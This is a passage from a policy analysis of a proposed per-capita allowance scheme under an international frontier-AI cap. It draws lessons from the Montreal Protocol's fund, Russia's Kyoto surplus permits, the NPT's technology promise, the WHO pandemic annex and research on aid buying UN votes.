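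*Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), from the British think tank Policy Exchange, calls credible sanctions the most important reason for the Montreal Protocol's success. But the 1987 text already included the threat of trade bans, and China and India still stayed out until they were promised money. The threat was probably not enough by itself, although it had barely begun to take effect. Zhang (2009) points out in *Multilateral Trade Measures in a Post-2012 Climate Change Regime?* that members have hardly ever had to use the bans, because almost every country joined.

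Compliance has also been very high. By November 2026, countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports $4.5 billion in grants to 144 developing countries for 10,584 projects.

Several features of the fund probably helped. It began work in 1991, while the first limits on developing countries' CFC use took effect only in 1999, so governments could see the money before they had to cut anything. Developing countries held seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee. If the committee did not reach consensus, a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, so neither side could outvote the other. A developing country could also notify the treaty's other members that it could not comply because the promised money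 or technology had not arrived, and they could not start proceedings against it until they had met to consider its case.

The treaty also included a limit based on population. During the delay, a developing country could use no more than 0.3 kilograms per person of the original controlled chemicals, which would have allowed China about 330,000 tonnes a year. But later cuts started from a country's actual use if that was below the limit, so a populous country with little industry did not keep a large allowance.

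The sums were small. If China and India had received all of the extra $80 million, it would have come to about four cents per person. India's total from the fund, $345 million according to the Ozone Secretariat, is about 2% of what India would earn from AI allowances in one year of the $100 billion market. Small payments were enough because they covered a modest cost and chemical companies were developing substitutes that did the same job. A country that wants to build frontier AI has no substitute that would let it give up that ambition for so little money. DeSombre, in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the ozone negotiations "remarkably particular", and Pfluger doubts that other treaties can copy them.

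Even this fund depends on donors. In November 2026, governments meeting in Kigali agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million was new money. The treaty's technical panel had estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion was needed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the agreed amount covers 41% to 57% of that. The Ozone Secretariat, however, considers the package adequate.

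### Russia's surplus permits

The Kyoto Protocol is the closest precedent for using a saleable entitlement to bring a state into a binding limit. It limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012 and let countries that emitted less than their limits sell the difference. Russia's limit was its 1990 emissions level, but its heavy industry had since collapsed with the Soviet Union. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) shows Russian emissions in 2005 at 28.7% below the limit. Russia could therefore expect to sell more than a quarter of its permits, a surplus critics called "hot air", without cutting emissions further.

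Russia's case shows how a government responds to permits it can sell for profit. However, Russia was not a developing state, and it received its surplus permits through grandfathering, the rule that population shares would replace.

Barrett attributes Russia's participation to the surplus. This explains well why Russia accepted the deal in 1997 and signed it in 1999, but less well why it took until November 2004 to ratify. In between, the permits lost much of their expected value because President George W. Bush withdrew American support in March 2001, which removed the largest likely buyer. By 2005, American emissions were 23.3 percentage points above the limit the United States would have had. Weighted by the two countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, this excess was about 1.7 times Russia's surplus. The economist Christoph Böhringer calculated in 2002 that, without American demand,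 the permit price could drop to zero unless sellers held permits back.

The American withdrawal also gave Russia a veto. The protocol could take effect only after countries that produced at least 55% of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 had ratified it. The United States accounted for about 36% and Russia for 17%, so the other countries could reach only 47% without them.

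Russia used this position to ask for more. In 2001 it persuaded the other governments to nearly double the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. It also wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which required the European Union's agreement. The two sides settled their terms on 21 May 2004. President Vladimir Putin said that day that the EU's flexibility would improve Russia's attitude to Kyoto, and promised to speed up ratification. Parliament approved the treaty in October, although Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, had campaigned against it.

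The timing suggests that European support on trade persuaded Russia to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, though Putin may also have wanted credit for saving the treaty. Nobody can tell whether the WTO deal alone would have been enough. Russia's surplus of emission allowances meant it could comply without cutting its emissions, so it needed a much smaller inducement from the EU than a country facing real cuts would have.

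The entitlement helped persuade Russia to ratify a treaty that required nothing difficult of it, but did not secure a lasting commitment. Russia easily met its first limit, sold relatively little of its surplus, and refused to take on a second limit from 2013, when the rules became less generous.

Population shares would be just as exposed to the loss of a buyer. In the example where American developers use 60% of the AI cap and Chinese developers use the rest, American companies would buy about 70% of the shares sold. If the United States left, sellers would lose most of their income from selling shares just when the other members most needed them to stay.

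Kyoto also shows how bargaining over permits can weaken a limit. After the United States withdrew, Canada, Japan and Russia demanded generous credit for their forests. Barrett describes the result as more participation in exchange for a less effective treaty. An AI treaty could guard against this by fixing the total risk before dividing it, but negotiators who needed one more large signatory would be tempted to renegotiate the total.

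Most developing countries joined Kyoto without receiving emissions permits. According to Barrett, they joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions. They could earn money by selling credits from clean energy projects, but Zhang notes that some gained little from this. Many countries without frontier AI might likewise ratify an AI cap without a large payment, because it would not require them to cut anything.

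### Nuclear technology for renouncing the bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 offered technology instead of money. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and provided for the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge. The nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament in Article VI.

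About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Only a few countries have built nuclear weapons since 1968, although North Korea did so after announcing its withdrawal from the treaty, and Iraq and Libya ran secret weapons programmes while they were members.

Article IV, which promises access to peaceful nuclear technology, probably explains a modest part of why states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state is safer if its neighbours give up the bomb, and it may be willing to give up its own in return. The United States had promised to protect allies such as Germany and Japan. Both the United States and the Soviet Union pressed other countries to join, and governments that never planned to build a bomb gave up little by doing so. India and Pakistan, which had serious rivals and wanted to keep the option of building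 one, refused to join.

Developing countries have complained for decades that the technology did not arrive as promised. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened export controls. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, said the controls violated Article IV. They also objected that the International Atomic Energy Agency pays for much of its technical help from voluntary contributions, and they have repeatedly asked for funding that is "sufficient, assured and predictable".

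In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their main restriction, although it had never joined the treaty and had tested more weapons in 1998. Countries that had accepted the limits could fairly ask what they had gained. An inducement is much weaker if an important state can get the same benefit without joining, and if India refused an AI cap, the frontier powers would be similarly tempted to give it the benefits anyway.

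Technology offered as an inducement can also help a country break its promise. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and found that countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later faced a security threat. Some may have sought the help because they already wanted a bomb, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Allowances would pose less of this risk than sharing chips or model designs.

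Belfield models the proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the NPT and expects it, like the nuclear regime, to take a long time to build. The agreement's chip guarantee would need firmer terms than Article IV of the NPT, because that article's phrase "fullest possible exchange" let exporters decide what was possible.

### Vaccines in return for pathogen samples

The newest case is the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The WHO describes it as legally binding, but states cannot sign it until its most contentious part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, is added. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of germs that could cause a pandemic. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they were producing, at least half of that as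 donations and the rest at affordable prices.

The offer responds to the COVID-19 pandemic, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccines. It differs from population shares in that developing countries would supply something companies need. The WHO would also distribute the products according to health risk and need, which avoids Posner and Sunstein's objection to per-capita permits.

Governments approved the agreement's principles without settling this exchange and were still arguing about it 18 months later. When talks opened on 14 September 2026, almost every regional bloc that spoke wanted contracts with manufacturers (Cullinan 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). On 2 November, Algeria, speaking for African states, rejected "access by design and benefit by convenience", Pakistan's delegate said that countries would share confidently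 "when they can see what comes back", and Indonesia's said that no country wanted to depend on charity (Cullinan 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

African states have proposed that each country or region keep control of its pathogen samples and data. Before using either, a company would need to sign an access agreement with that country or region and a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) doubts that this would give developing countries much leverage, because a company could often get the same pathogen from another source. Love favors enforcing benefit-sharing when a company seeks permission to sell its product, because governments control that step and would not have to prove which sample the company used.

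AI allowances would likewise be valuable to a populous state only if the frontier powers stopped their own companies from developing AI without them. If the US government didn't enforce that requirement, India could refuse to sell and American developers would continue anyway. Sellers would have more leverage if every member also agreed to exclude from its market any model developed without allowances.

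Disputes over technical definitions have slowed the pandemic talks too. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that delegates in September disagreed over which germs have "pandemic potential" and how to set up the advisory group. They saw their positions moving closer but reached no consensus. A unit of AI risk would be much harder to define than a dangerous germ, and much more money would depend on the definition.

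The talks ended on 13 November without an annex. Governments promised to finish it for the assembly in May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The delay shows that developing countries will hold up an agreement they broadly want if its benefits are not enforceable. No government has yet had a finished offer to accept or refuse, so the delay is not evidence that benefit-sharing fails as an inducement.

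### Aid and votes at the United Nations

Researchers have much more data on payments for votes than on payments for joining treaties. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid that developing countries received before, during and after two-year terms on the Council. While a country held a seat, its American aid rose by 59% (about $16 million a year on average) and its aid from UN agencies rose by 8% (about $1 million). In years with important Council business, identified by counting newspaper articles, the gains were about $45 million from the United States and $8 million from the UN.

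Aid went back down when a country left the Security Council, so the seat itself probably caused the increase. This is strong evidence that the United States gave more attention to governments with valuable votes. But the study measured aid and did not show how often it changed a vote. Yemen voted against authorising force in Iraq in 1990 despite an American warning, and the United States then cut off most of its aid.

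Axel Dreher, Peter Nunnenkamp and Rainer Thiele (2008) examined votes directly in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, using data on 143 countries from 1973 to 2002. Countries that received more American aid voted with the United States more often, and the link was clearest for budget support and grants that recipients could spend freely. Governments could spend allowance income freely too. The researchers found no comparable pattern for the other large Western donors, so the result may depend on American power or on how deliberately the United States uses its aid. They tried to account for the possibility that the United States gives more to countries that are already friendly to it, but this is difficult to rule out with records of past aid.

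Research on China has mostly asked whether votes attract aid. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Andreas Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) studied Chinese finance in Africa from 2000. It found that aid in the strict sense went disproportionately to countries that voted with China in the General Assembly and did not recognise Taiwan, while loans on commercial terms followed economic interests. The Economist, drawing on an earlier version of this research, reported in 2016 that an African country voting with China an extra 10% of the time could expect 86% more aid. That estimate covers only Africa, and the extra aid may have been a reward to governments that already agreed with China.

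None of these studies measured whether a state obeyed a binding limit. A vote is public and takes a moment, so a donor can easily check what it paid for. Enforcement goes on for years, much of it out of sight. A government that has already been paid for its vote has no financial reason to enforce the rules afterwards, but one that expects regular payments might. Leaving out other motives, it will comply if

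chance of detection × income lost if caught > gain from cheating

In the three-state example, South earns $6 billion a year from its allowances and could earn $5 billion by secretly hosting developers for a year. If the treaty suspended South's allowance income for one year after a violation, inspectors would need at least an 83% chance of catching South to deter it. If the suspension lasted five years, a 17% chance would be enough. Regular allowance income could therefore deter violations in a way that a one-off payment for a vote cannot, provided that the allowance price didn't fall too far and the other members were willing to suspend a country as important as India.

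### Which features population shares would have

Four treaties are too few to prove what makes an inducement work, and they dealt with very different problems. But the ozone fund had three features that the other offers lacked or had only in part: help arrived before the limits, staying out was costly, and recipients had an equal say in running the scheme. *Financing for Climate* (2024) similarly credits the fund's coverage of nearly all compliance costs and the rule that both the donor and recipient groups had to agree to every decision.

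| | Help before limits applied | Cost of staying out | Recipients' say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone fund | Yes, by about eight years | Trade bans | Half the committee seats and a joint veto | Nearly all states joined and phased out the chemicals |
| Russia's Kyoto permits | Permits valid from 2008, when limits began | Loss of the permits | A veto over the treaty taking effect | Ratified after a separate trade deal, refused a second limit |
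| NPT, Article IV | Some technical help | Limits on nuclear trade, later lifted for India | Little over the suppliers' export rules | Nearly all states joined, a few cheated |
| Pandemic Agreement | Not settled | Not settled | A seat in the talks, future governance disputed | Annex unfinished |
| Population shares of an AI cap | No, unless buyers pay in advance | Loss of allowances, and of chips if the treaty says so | None, unless the treaty adds it | Untested |

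Population shares alone would have only part of one of these features. A state that stayed out would lose its allowance income, but that loss would be trivial for small states.

Payment in advance would be fairly easy to add. When a state ratified, the frontier powers could buy some of its first years' allowances at a price fixed in the treaty. The government could then hire inspectors before the cap took effect, and it would have some protection if the market price turned out to be low. But it might take the money and leave the treaty. The ozone fund reduced this risk by paying for many projects in instalments, after checks on a country's progress, and an AI treaty could do the same with the part of the payment meant for enforcement.

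Covering each country's costs would be harder to combine with population shares. The ozone fund could give more to a country with many CFC factories, but a population formula would not give more to a country with many data centres to inspect. A separate enforcement fund, financed by a small levy on allowance sales, could cover those inspection costs. A 2% levy would raise up to $2 billion a year in the $100 billion market, about nine times the yearly value of the ozone fund's latest budget.

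The equal say would be the hardest feature to obtain. The ozone treaty's double majority is a working precedent for giving states without frontier developers a joint veto over changes to the cap. But at the London meeting, a major contributor insisted that the fund should not be a precedent for other negotiations, and the treaty says that it does not prejudge arrangements on other environmental issues. The United States accepted an equal say for developing countries in a fund that cost it about $13 million a year. In the $100 billion AI market, its companies could pay roughly 4,000 times as much.
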